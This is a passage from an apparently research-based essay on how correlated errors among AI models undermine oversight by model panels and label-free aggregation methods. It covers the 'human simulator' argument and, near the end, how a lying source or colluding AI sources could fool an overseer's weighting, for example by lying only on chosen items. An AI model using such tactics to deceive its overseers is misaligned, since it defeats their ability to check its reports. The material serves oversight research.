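Ai and colleagues looked at 13,886 MMLU questions on which at least two of their four stronger models had chosen the same wrong option. Majority voting got 17.2% of these right and OW-L got 24.8%, about the same as random guessing among four options. Choosing questions by the models' shared mistakes guarantees low scores, so these figures do not predict accuracy on hard questions in general. But an overseer without an answer key could not have identified these questions, and on each one she would have seen at least two models agree on a wrong answer.

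## Errors that AI systems share

When two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, even if different companies built them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options. When both models in a pair were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, whereas random errors would match 33% of the time. For 349 models on 12,032 other questions, most of which had ten options, wrong answers matched 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% for random errors.

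Shared origins can explain some of this overlap. Two of Meta's Llama models, one apparently built on the other, gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. But a Google model and one from the company Writer did so on 99.9%, and Kim and colleagues know of no public link between the two models.

More accurate models shared more of their errors. On the four-option questions, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched 13.5 percentage points more often than two average models, while being made by the same company added about 2 points. On the second set, the same difference in accuracy added 5 points, less than sharing a company (7) or a base architecture (8). Selection may explain part of the effect, because the questions that strong models still get wrong probably have tempting wrong options or faulty answer keys.

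Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. For example, two independent models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree on about 65% of them. If two models with those accuracies actually agree on 80%, κ is 0.42. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to each option.

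Such overlap distorts scores when one model grades another without an answer key, because the judge accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, Llama-3.1-70B scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. Across nine judges, Goel and colleagues found that a model's similarity to the judge predicted a higher score even after they controlled for the model's accuracy.

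### Where shared errors come from

Language models learn largely from text that people wrote, including the mistakes in it. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) gives the example of asking a model what happens if you break a mirror. A model trained to continue text may answer "seven years of bad luck", because such sentences often end that way. Other models trained on similar text would tend to give the same answer.

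Models can also lack the same information. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without internet access on 305 multiple-choice questions. Only one model correctly answered a question about a 2024 court ruling, which was probably issued too late to be in the models' training data. Two other questions depended on a government resolution that the models never received, and at most one model got each right.

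Models can choose the same wrong option even when they have the facts. In the law test, models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. They tended to pick a concrete, plausible option when the right answer was "both" or "none of the above". The level of agreement varies between questions, however. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 ten-option questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. If the models had picked wrong options at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. Its actual share ranged fairly evenly from 23% to 100%.

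Some shared errors look more like habits of answering than false beliefs. Ding (*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, 2026) found that GPT-4.1 and its smaller version chose option D only about 15% of the time, even after he shuffled the options. Fortuna and Bertalanič (*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, 2026) asked 15 models for rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. All 15 overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, which pulled their answers towards about a million. Similar training methods could explain such habits, but neither study tested this.

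Faulty answer keys can make models appear to share errors when their answers are right. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of their questions as possibly having a wrong key. Removing these questions changed the models' average error by only about 5%, so bad keys were not the main cause of the errors.

### Training towards what people believe

Systems could also share errors that they know to be errors. The Alignment Research Center studies this possibility under the name *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of getting a system to report what it knows. If developers train a system to answer questions by rewarding answers that match human judgements, it might become a *direct translator*, which reports its own conclusions, or a *human simulator*, which reports what it predicts a person would conclude.

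If the people never make a mistake, both kinds of system give the same answers in training and earn the same rewards. If someone does make a mistake, training favours the human simulator because, in the Center's words quoted by Astral Codex Ten, it "correctly copies the mistake". This is an argument about how training could go wrong, and it doesn't measure how often that happens.

Human simulators would be a serious problem for an overseer who compares systems. If several companies train on the judgements of similar people, their systems could all learn to predict the same beliefs. They would then agree with each other whether those beliefs were right or wrong.

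Suppose a human reviewer would judge 80% of the functions in the firm's program correctly. Systems B and C predict the reviewer's verdict, and each predicts it correctly 95% of the time. System A reports what it finds and is right 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to the reviewer's. B and C agree with each other on 90.5% of functions, and each agrees with A on 71.6%. The three-source formula then gives these results:

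| | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 74% |
| B | 77% | 95% |
| C | 77% | 95% |

The estimates actually measure how often each system matches the human reviewer. They rank the most accurate system last, and collecting more functions would make them more precise without correcting them. Adding more systems like B and C would make A look even more isolated.

### How many votes nine judges are worth

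We can express the cost of correlated errors as an *effective number of votes*, the number of independent sources that would carry as much information as the ones at hand. Score each judge 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right, and let φ be the correlation between two judges' scores, averaged over all pairs. Averaging k independent scores divides their variance by k. Correlation makes the variance of the average larger by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)φ, so k judges are worth

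k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. If φ is 0, all k votes count in full, and if φ is 1, the whole panel is worth one vote. For any φ above 0, the total can never exceed 1/φ, however many judges we add.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the judges classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli used their majority label as the answer key.

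The mean correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. The first five judges already provided 1.96, and adding any number of similar judges would not raise the total above about 2.6. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of pairs, barely more than the best single judge at 71.8%. Kohli calculated that nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%.

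All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs, and 9.1% of these unanimous verdicts were wrong. Kohli estimates that only about 0.02% would have been wrong if the judges had been independent.

Kohli repeated the test on a second set of sentence pairs, on choosing the better explanation of a short story, and on choosing the better of two chatbot responses:

| | Sentence pairs (MNLI) | Sentence pairs (SNLI) | Explanations | Responses |
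|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Weights based on accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Independent judges (predicted) | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

Neither Dawid–Skene nor weights based on accuracy closed more than 11% of the gap between majority voting and the prediction for independent judges, even though the accuracy weights used the answer key. Correlation is probably only part of the reason the weights did so little. On the first task, every judge was between 64% and 72% accurate, so weights proportional to accuracy were nearly equal and could rarely change the result of nine votes.

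The result doesn't seem to depend on ambiguous sentence pairs, although Kohli deliberately included many on which people disagreed. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people gave the same label, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

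Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much either. Pairs from the same family had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different families. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the remaining seven were together worth 1.93 votes, less than the original nine judges were worth.

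### Two systems that accept the same false claim

An overseer who uses one system to check another learns nothing when both make the same mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call this *false agreement* and measure it as the share of false claims that both systems accept. If the systems accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between these errors, then

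false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that independent systems would have by chance, and the second is the overlap that correlation adds. With error rates of 10% and 5%, independent systems would share an error on 0.5% of false claims. If the worse system also made all of the better system's errors, they would share an error on 5%.

The formula also helps explain what happens as models improve. Suppose two models each accept 30% of false claims and have a correlation of 0.2. They both accept 13.2% of false claims, so each shares 44% of the other's errors. If two better models each accept 10% and have a correlation of 0.5, they both accept only 5.5%, but each shares 55% of the other's errors. The overseer faces fewer shared errors, but comparing the models exposes a smaller fraction of the errors that remain.

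Gorbett and colleagues tested whether it helps to pair models from different families. They used 15 open models from five families and five collections of true and false claims. They read each model's verdict from its internal activity with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on labelled claims, and tried two ways of fitting it:

| Type of probe | Pairing | Error correlation | False agreement |
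|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | same family | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Mass-mean | different families | 0.26 | 8.9% |
| Logistic | same family | 0.42 | 8.4% |
| Logistic | different families | 0.35 | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation with both probes, but false agreement fell by less than a point with the mass-mean probe and rose slightly with the logistic probe. Two families had only one model each, so those models could appear only in mixed pairs. They were less accurate than average, which made mixed pairs look worse. Without them, false agreement with the logistic probe was 8.4% for both mixed and same-family pairs, and the mass-mean result did not change.

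The correlation term accounts for only about half of false agreement, so a modest reduction in correlation has little effect. False agreement varied widely between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%. A less accurate checker can easily cancel the benefit of diversity. If the system under review accepts 20% of false claims, a checker from the same family that accepts 10%, with a correlation of 0.4, gives false agreement of 6.8%. A checker from another family that accepts 15%, with a correlation of 0.25, gives 6.6%.

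The probes' higher accuracy also explains why they shared fewer errors than the models' written verdicts. With the share of accepted claims held equal, false agreement was 13.3% for written verdicts and 9.1% for mass-mean probes, but the probes' errors were at least as correlated as the verdicts' errors. Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key, because both models accept a claim and its opposite.

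### When every model is wrong

Correlations between pairs don't determine how a larger panel behaves. Here are two imaginary panels of three models that answer yes-or-no questions:

| | All three wrong | Exactly two wrong | Exactly one wrong | None wrong | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First panel | 25% | 0% | 75% | 0% | 75% |
| Second panel | 0% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% |

If the errors are spread evenly over the models, each model in both panels is wrong half the time and the errors of any two models in a panel have a correlation of zero. The formula for effective votes gives three for both panels, but the majority is right three times as often in the first panel as in the second.

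In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) proves that pairwise correlations do not determine how often all the models are wrong at once. If this rate is β, any method that selects one of the models' answers can be right on at most 1 − β of the questions, whatever weights it uses.

Chen gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. All 18 models tested on 63 hard programming problems failed the same 5.

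By contrast, at least one of 52 models was right on each graduate-level science question with four options. Chen then removed the options from 79 of these questions, and there were 10 that no model answered correctly. The multiple-choice result is weak evidence of what the models knew, because in a large panel some model will usually pick the right option by luck.

The same caution applies to the law test. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, and Manrique and colleagues took this to mean that the models collectively "know" the answers. But each question had four options, so 15 models guessing at random would include a right answer 98.7% of the time. It is more informative to compare the majority vote, which scored 84.3%, with the best single model, which scored 90.5%.

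### Asking the same model again

Repeated answers from one model often share the same errors. Ding analysed 265,000 answers collected by 53 members of a graduate computing course, with 50 answers per question from each model. On graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and in those cases the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. Across the twelve combinations of model, prompt and test, the rank correlation between agreement and correctness was positive but only 0.20 to 0.59.

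Ding also compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 of the science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14, and chose the same wrong option on 10 of those. Given how often each model chose each letter, chance alone would produce about five matches. GPT-4.1's overlap with Claude Haiku 4.5 was similar, but its overlap with Claude Opus 4.7 was smaller and could have been chance. The samples are small and the answer key may be wrong for some questions, so this is weaker evidence than Kim and colleagues' comparison of hundreds of models.

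In Fortuna and Bertalanič's study of numerical estimates, averaging 30 answers from one model reduced its error by a median of 1.7%. A median of 91% of the variation in a model's error came from its average error on each question, which every answer shared and averaging could not remove. If the answers to each question had been independent and centred on the truth, high and low answers would have partly cancelled out, and averaging would have reduced the error by at least 74%.

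Mixing models helped somewhat more. Teams of five different models with similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams of copies of each one. But none of 4,928 mixtures did significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. Among mixtures of five models, a mixture's error closely followed its members' average error (correlation 0.98) but was almost unrelated to how correlated their errors were (−0.10). All the models were open, had at most 72 billion parameters, and did not use extended reasoning.

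Letting copies of a model see and revise one another's answers reduced the spread of their estimates by 93%, but left the error they shared on each question almost unchanged. An overseer who saw only the final answers would see much closer agreement, even though the answers were hardly more accurate.

### Why weights can still help

These results seem hard to square with those of Rozza and colleagues, whose label-free weights gave large gains. The conflict mostly disappears when we compare the same quantities:

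| Panel | Equal votes | Label-free weights | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine small models, one answer each | 63.0% | 72.3% | 75.0% |
| Nine small models, eight answers each | 71.4% | 76.9% | 75.0% |
| Kohli's nine judges, MNLI | 72.0% | 70.7% | 71.8% |
| Kohli's nine judges, SNLI | 77.7% | 77.6% | 84.2% |

Label-free weights did not beat the best single model in either study when each model gave one answer. Rozza and colleagues beat it only with eight answers per model, and mainly on mathematics problems, where mistaken models can give many different answers. Kohli's tasks had only two or three options, so models could more easily make the same error.

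The studies also measure success differently. The 9.3-point gain from weighting single answers is measured against a majority vote, while Kohli's 11% is a share of the distance to an ideal panel of independent judges. A method can do well on the first measure and poorly on the second.

The small models also varied widely in accuracy, so weights could help a lot just by reducing the influence of the weak ones. Kohli's judges were much closer in accuracy on MNLI, which left less to gain. Chen found that mixing strong and weak models can lower accuracy. Across all 455 possible trios from a pool of 15 models, the majority vote on a hard test was on average 10 points less accurate than the trio's best member. When Chen matched models for accuracy, a trio of different models beat three answers from the best single model by an average of 2.7 points.

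Dawid–Skene and accuracy weights don't always beat a majority vote, even when the judges differ in accuracy. On SNLI, the best judge was right and the majority wrong on at least 6.5% of the pairs, but neither method was more accurate than the majority.

Label-free weights can tolerate some shared error if it affects all the sources equally. Suppose that misleading comments make A, B and C all wrong on some of the firm's functions, and that on the rest they are independently right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time. The three-source formula then gives these estimates:

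| Functions with misleading comments | A: true | A: estimated | B and C: true | B and C: estimated | Who wins when B and C oppose A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 90% | 60% | 60% | A |
| 10% | 81% | 83% | 54% | 68% | A |
| 15% | 77% | 83% | 51% | 71% | B and C |

The formula always ranks the sources correctly but overrates B and C more than A. When 10% of the functions have misleading comments, A's weight of 1.59 is still slightly higher than the combined 1.55 of B and C. At 15%, B and C have a combined weight of 1.83 against A's 1.61, so the overseer is again using a majority vote, which is right on 67% of functions, compared with 77% for A alone. The overseer can't detect this from the reports, because independent sources with accuracies of 83%, 71% and 71% would produce the same three agreement rates.

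## Methods that allow for dependence between sources

Three agreement rates are just enough to work out three accuracies, so they can't also be used to check whether the sources are independent. More sources, or questions with many possible wrong answers, give the overseer more information, so she can look for sources that repeat one another and give their reports less weight.

### Copying between websites

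Websites often copy from each other without saying so. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) showed how to find likely copiers from the data alone. Two sites that give the same wrong date of birth have probably copied, because independent sites could have picked any of many wrong dates, whereas sites that agree on the correct date may both have looked it up.

The calculation compares the probability of each observation with and without copying. Suppose that an independent site is wrong about 20% of items and chooses equally often among 100 wrong values, and that a copier takes 80% of its values from the other site.

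| On one item, the two sites give | If independent | If one copies | Factor in favour of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same true value | 0.64 | 0.768 | 1.2 |
| the same false value | 0.0004 | 0.16 | 400 |
| different values | 0.36 | 0.072 | 0.2 |

If two independent sites are each wrong 20% of the time, both are wrong 4% of the time, and they give the same false value in only 1 in 100 of those cases. If one site instead copies the other's value 80% of the time, they share a false value about 16% of the time (0.2 × 0.8).

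Suppose the two sites both report on ten items and disagree on two. If one in five pairs of sites involves copying, the starting odds of copying are one to four. If the eight values they agree on are all true, the odds become 0.25 × 1.2⁸ × 0.2² = 0.043, or a 4% probability of copying. If one of the eight is false, the probability is 93%.

A shared false value is much weaker evidence of copying when there are few wrong answers to choose from. It multiplies the odds of copying by about 12 on questions with four options, but by only about 4 on yes-or-no questions. Asking for the faulty line of code as well as a verdict would also help here, because it allows more possible wrong answers.

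To use this test, the overseer has to know which values are false, which is what she is trying to find out. Dong and colleagues handle this circularity in the usual way, by alternating between estimating which sources copy and estimating which values are true. A source that has probably copied an answer adds only a fraction of a vote. With the 80% copying rate, an original and its copier together count as 1.2 votes.

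In the paper's example, five sources list the employers of five researchers. Two of the sources copy from a third, which is often wrong, so a majority vote gets three of the five researchers wrong. At first, the method assigns an 87% probability that the two other sources, which agree on three researchers, are also dependent. After it accepts their shared values as true, that probability drops to 18%. The method gets four researchers right, and all five when it also estimates each source's accuracy. It has to account for copying from the first round, because otherwise a much-copied source could win the first vote, and its errors would then be treated as true values that any good source might share.

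Dong and colleagues tested the method on author lists from 877 online bookshops and checked the results against the covers of 100 books. A majority vote got 71% of the lists completely right. Estimating only the shops' accuracy raised this to 79%, allowing only for copying between shops raised it to 83%, and doing both raised it to 87%.

The factor of 400 depends on all wrong values being equally likely, which is inaccurate when language models tend to choose the same tempting option. In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) correct for this by using the other models' wrong answers to calculate how often two independent models would match when both fail. They count only matches beyond that rate as dependence. If the other models split 80%, 10% and 10% over three wrong options, the expected rate is 66%, so a match is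 weak evidence of dependence. With an even split, the expected rate is 33%.

One study measured how entangled 18 models were and gave less weight to verifiers that were entangled with each other or with the model under review. This weighting was 3.5 points more accurate than a majority vote. But measuring entanglement requires questions with known answers, so it doesn't help an overseer who has none.

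### Groups with a common teacher

AI systems can give dependent answers without copying each other, for example because they learned from the same material. Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers*, add one hidden variable for each group of dependent sources and compare it to an unobserved teacher. Each source in the group repeats the teacher's answer with errors of its own. The teachers' errors are independent given the true answer.

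They find the groups from the covariances between sources. If all sources are conditionally independent, each covariance is the product of two numbers, one for each source. For any four sources, it follows that

r₁₂ × r₃₄ = r₁₄ × r₃₂

because each side multiplies the same four numbers. If sources 1 and 2 have the same teacher, r₁₂ no longer follows the pattern and the two sides differ.

Suppose four sources are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions with balanced answers. If they are independent, every covariance is 0.36 and both sides equal 0.13. If sources 1 and 2 instead each repeat 90% of the answers of a teacher who is right 87.5% of the time, they are still 80% accurate, but r₁₂ rises to 0.64 and the left side to 0.23. For each pair of sources, the method adds up the absolute differences between the two sides over all choices of the other two sources, then puts the pair in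 the same group if the total is high.

After grouping the systems by teacher, the method can reuse an estimator that assumes independence. It runs the estimator within each group to estimate the teacher's answers, then runs it on those answers to estimate the truth, so ten systems with the same teacher count as one source.

Jaffe and colleagues tried this on programs that search DNA data for cancer mutations. The table shows the average of the error rates on true and false mutations for three datasets:

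| Data | Majority vote | Assuming independence | Assuming independence, true accuracies known | Allowing for groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 2.8% | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| S2 | 4.0% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| S3 | 4.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 1.8% |

Allowing for groups of dependent sources lowered the error every time, while knowing the programs' true accuracies made no difference here. Large groups are harder to find, however. In a simulation with 20 sources and one dependent group, the method came close to the best possible result when the group had up to six members, and did worse when it was larger.

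### Hidden influences and linked pairs

A source can belong to more than one group. Judges from several companies may all prefer long answers, and two of them may also give higher scores to answers with fake citations. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) therefore assumes that every judge's score reflects both the answer's quality and one or more hidden *confounders*, such as its length.

The simpler version of CARE splits the inverse of the judges' covariance matrix into two parts. One part has few non-zero entries and describes direct links between particular judges. The other is built from a few patterns that run through many judges, which correspond to quality and the confounders. The split doesn't identify which pattern is quality, so CARE assumes it is the strongest one. If judges responded more strongly to length than to quality, CARE would measure length instead, so Zhao, Shin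 and colleagues suggest checking against a small set of human ratings. A second version, for yes-or-no verdicts and preferences, also compares three groups of judges at a time.

CARE was tested with 11 to 20 small judges on 12 datasets. On all six datasets with numerical scores, the first version had the lowest error, about 17% below the error of a simple average of the judges. On five of the other six, one of the two versions was best, but an overseer would have had to know which version to use. On one of these datasets, the first version scored 54.3%, the second 69.5% and a majority vote 62.6%. In ratings of scientific peer reviews, one of the confounders had a correlation of 0.49 with the length of the review, which fits the idea that judges respond to length.

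In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) link the judges directly in their main model instead of using hidden confounders. For yes-or-no verdicts, they add a number W for each pair of judges. A positive W makes it more likely that both say yes, and a negative W makes it less likely. This is an Ising model, which physicists use for magnets whose atoms influence one another.

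If the sources depend on each other in the same way whether the true answer is yes or no, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights and a threshold that account for the dependence. If the dependence differs between the two cases, the level of agreement is also evidence about the answer. Imagine 100 judges who each say yes half the time, whatever the truth is. When the true answer is no, they vote independently and split roughly 50 to 50. When it is yes, they follow one another and split about 80 to 20, with either side equally likely to be the majority. A single vote provides no information about the answer, and neither does any number of votes under a method that assumes independence. An overseer who knew about the dependence could infer the answer from how lopsided the vote was.

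Such a flexible model needs many judges. Three judges can vote in eight combinations, which give seven independent frequencies, but the full model for three judges has 13 unknowns. The frequencies outnumber the unknowns only when there are at least six judges. Balasubramanian and colleagues used six, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, and report better results than the classical methods when judging relevance, toxicity and summaries.

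Rozza and colleagues tried another hidden variable on their nine small models. They gave each question a *lure*, a wrong answer that may attract a whole group of models, and gave each model its own susceptibility to it. They tried grouping the models by training ancestry and also putting all nine in one group. Although the models share errors, adding the lure slightly lowered accuracy. One possible reason is that a lure for the whole pool is hard to distinguish from the true answer, since both attract many models.

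### One vote per model family

AI agents often run on the same underlying model with different instructions, so some of their dependence is easy to predict. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) tested truth discovery on 13 such agents. Six ran on Llama 3.2, four on Qwen2.5 and three on other models. All the models were open and had at most 14 billion parameters. The Llama agents were the largest group but also the least accurate on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. They were right 43–49% of the time, compared with 76–83% for the Qwen agents and 61–63% for the others.

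The BP-TD algorithm starts from the one-coin Dawid–Skene model and gives each agent in a group of k a factor of 1/k, so the group counts as about one vote. When it estimates the answers, it multiplies each agent's log-odds weight by this factor. Otherwise, it alternates between estimating answers and estimating reliabilities as usual.

All agents start with the same reliability, so the first round is a vote weighted by 1/k. Suppose the six Llama agents and one of the three others choose option A, while the four Qwen agents and the remaining two choose B. A wins a plain vote by 7 to 6. If each family has one vote, B wins by 3 to 2.

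BP-TD can group agents by base model, by whether they agree more often than some threshold, or by shared errors, as copy detection does. Grouping by shared errors fails when one group dominates the vote, because the method then takes that group's answers as the truth and finds no errors in them. Berti-Equille showed this by adding invented agents that all gave the same wrong answer to each question from ARC, a school-level reasoning test. Grouping by base model kept accuracy at about 86%. When the invented agents had no common base model on record, accuracy was about 72% with grouping by agreement and 46% with grouping by shared errors.

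She compared BP-TD with other methods on four multiple-choice tests. SciQ covers school science, and TruthfulQA offers popular misconceptions as wrong answers.

| Method | MMLU | SciQ | TruthfulQA | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 62.4% | 96.9% | 65.0% | 84.7% |
| BP-TD, grouped by base model | 71.6% | 97.6% | 58.6% | 87.9% |
| BP-TD, grouped by agreement | 71.6% | 96.9% | 61.5% | 83.2% |
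| BP-TD without groups | 51.3% | 96.9% | 56.6% | 84.9% |
| Dawid–Skene | 50.0% | 96.9% | 55.1% | 84.0% |
| Accu (copy detection) | 53.0% | 96.9% | 56.2% | 85.0% |
| CARE | 58.0% | 95.9% | 68.3% | 85.9% |
| Ising model (simplified) | 62.0% | 96.9% | 59.3% | 85.1% |
| Best agent, chosen with labels | 82.3% | 97.6% | 80.1% | 90.5% |

BP-TD's gain over a majority vote was statistically significant only on MMLU, where it shrank to 3.3 points on a larger set of 10,000 questions. Correlation fusion, another method for correlated sources, did about as well as BP-TD on the smaller set, at 74.3%. The comparison may be unfair to CARE, since Berti-Equille had to convert each multiple-choice question into several yes-or-no items and suspects this format doesn't suit CARE.

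Dawid–Skene did badly on MMLU because it followed the Llama agents. Its answers matched their most common answer on 98.8% of questions, and that answer was right only 47% of the time. This also distorted its reliability estimates, which had a rank correlation of −0.62 with the agents' true accuracies, compared with +0.94 for BP-TD when it grouped agents by agreement. Dawid–Skene beat a majority vote on simulated agents with independent errors, so dependence explains its failure on MMLU.

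Nearly all of BP-TD's gain in accuracy came from the weights of 1/k. In the label-free versions, further rounds changed accuracy by at most 1.3 points, but they are needed to estimate reliability.

BP-TD helps only if the largest group is wrong more often than the other agents. Berti-Equille checked this on 713 smaller pools for each test. On MMLU, grouping by base model beat a majority vote in 98% of the randomly chosen pools where the largest group was not the most accurate, typically by 10 points, but lost in 84% of those where the largest group was the most accurate, typically by 3 points. Adding ten slightly altered copies of the best agent to the full pool raised the majority vote's accuracy from 61% to 81%, while BP-TD stayed at about 71% because it counted the copies as one voter.

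An overseer without labels can't tell whether BP-TD would help. Berti-Equille tried two statistics that need no labels, and across all the tests combined, neither was much better than chance at predicting this. With 20 labelled questions, picking the best single agent was more accurate than every method of combining answers on three of the four tests.

She also notes that larger commercial models might behave differently. The base model may be a poor guide to dependence among these models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined three leading judges from different providers, each 91–93% accurate, and found an average error correlation of 0.56. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Grouping by base model would still give each judge a full vote.

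### Errors that some sources share

In the firm's program, B and C are human simulators that predict the verdicts of a reviewer who is right about 80% of the functions, so they share some errors. A makes its own errors and is right about 90% of the time. If the overseer notices how closely B and C agree and counts them as one source, she has only two sources left, and she can't tell from their agreement rate alone which is better.

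Suppose she adds two more systems, D and E, which are as accurate as A and make independent errors. The test of Jaffe and colleagues now reveals that B and C belong together, because r(B,C) × r(A,D) is 0.52 while r(B,D) × r(A,C) is only 0.19. But two explanations fit the reports equally well:

| | Accuracy of A, D and E | Accuracy of B and C |
|---|---|---|
| B and C have a common teacher, who is right 80% of the time | 90% | 77% |
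| A, D and E have a common teacher, who is right 80% of the time | 74% | 95% |

In the second explanation, the reviewer is always right and A, D and E share the mistakes. More functions would make the two clusters clearer but wouldn't show which one is truthful. To choose, the overseer needs a fact from outside the reports, for instance that the developers of B and C trained them on human verdicts. Deceptive sources may also disagree on purpose to hide that they belong to the same cluster.

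### Errors that every source shares

If A predicted the reviewer's verdict as well as B and C do, no second cluster would appear. Each pair of systems would agree on 90.5% of functions, and the three-source formula would give each system an accuracy of 95%. Their true accuracy would be 77%, but their reports would look exactly like those of three independent systems that were right 95% of the time.

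We can state this generally. Let h be the answer that the sources' common evidence suggests, and suppose that each source depends on the truth only through h and otherwise makes independent errors. The probability of a set of reports is then

P(reports) = Σₕ P(h) × ∏ₛ P(r(s) | h)

The true answer doesn't appear in this formula, so even unlimited reports could at best determine how closely each source follows h. The reports would be the same whether h was always right, right 80% of the time or never right. The formula is the Dawid–Skene model with h in place of the true answer. Jaffe and colleagues mention the same ambiguity in their model, where a single teacher shared by all the sources can take the place of the true answer.

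Modeling dependence in more detail can't remove the need to assume which hidden variable is the truth. CARE assumes that the strongest common pattern is quality, and Jaffe and colleagues assume that the truth is what connects the separate groups.

Even when the reports reveal a common influence, they may not show whether it makes the systems more or less accurate. Suppose that A, B and C always agree on 10% of the firm's functions, half of which are open, and on the rest are independently right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time. The 10% could be easy functions that every system gets right, or functions with misleading comments that every system gets wrong. A's overall accuracy is 91% in the first case and 81% in the second, but the reports follow the same pattern in both.

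*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that four models all gave the same wrong answer to about 2% of 198 science problems. On one physics problem, all four calculated that a particle in an accelerator would make 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536, because they had made the same modelling assumption. Sending disputed cases to a human expert would not catch such errors. *JuryProbe* (2026) points out that a panel looks most reliable when all its judges accept the same false claim.

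## Sources that lie, alone or together

A source that lies can choose to report a wrong answer on every item or only on the one that matters. It can also coordinate with other sources to report the same falsehood, which is called *collusion*. By contrast, a misleading comment in a program can fool every system that reads it, but nobody chooses which functions it affects.

### A lone liar

Suppose that A and B are honest and independently right about 80% of yes-or-no items, while L knows every answer and always reports the opposite. A and B agree on 68% of items, and each agrees with L on only 20%. The three-source formula then gives L an edge of 1 or −1, and an overseer who assumes that most sources beat chance will pick −1. She can now reverse L's reports and get every answer right. (With ten possible answers she would gain much less, because each of L's reports would rule out only one of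 them.)

L does more harm if it lies less often:

| Share of items L lies about | L's accuracy | L's log-odds weight | Honest 80% sources needed to outvote a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0% | −∞ | none |
| 9 in 10 | 10% | −2.20 | none |
| half | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 1 in 20 | 95% | 2.94 | 3 |
| 1 in 200 | 99.5% | 5.29 | 4 |

The last two weights are correct as averages but misleading for the items L has chosen to lie about. The log-odds rule assumes that a source is equally likely to be wrong about any item, whereas L is always right about most items and always wrong about a few.

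Agreement rates are little help in finding such a source. If L told the truth about all 200 functions in the firm's program, it would agree with A on about 160 of them, give or take six, and a single lie would change that count by only one.

### Two colluders who share a coin flip

In a hypothetical panel of five sources, three are honest, and each is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. The other two collude. They ignore the questions, flip one coin for each item, and both report the result.

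The Dawid–Skene model looks for the reliabilities that make the reports most probable. We can measure the fit in bits: if an explanation gives the reports on an item a probability of q, it costs −log₂ q bits, so a lower cost means a better fit. Here are the average costs per item of crediting each group:

| | Honest sources 80% accurate, colluders guessing | Colluders always right, honest sources guessing |
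|---|---|---|
| Three honest reports | 2.76 | 3.00 |
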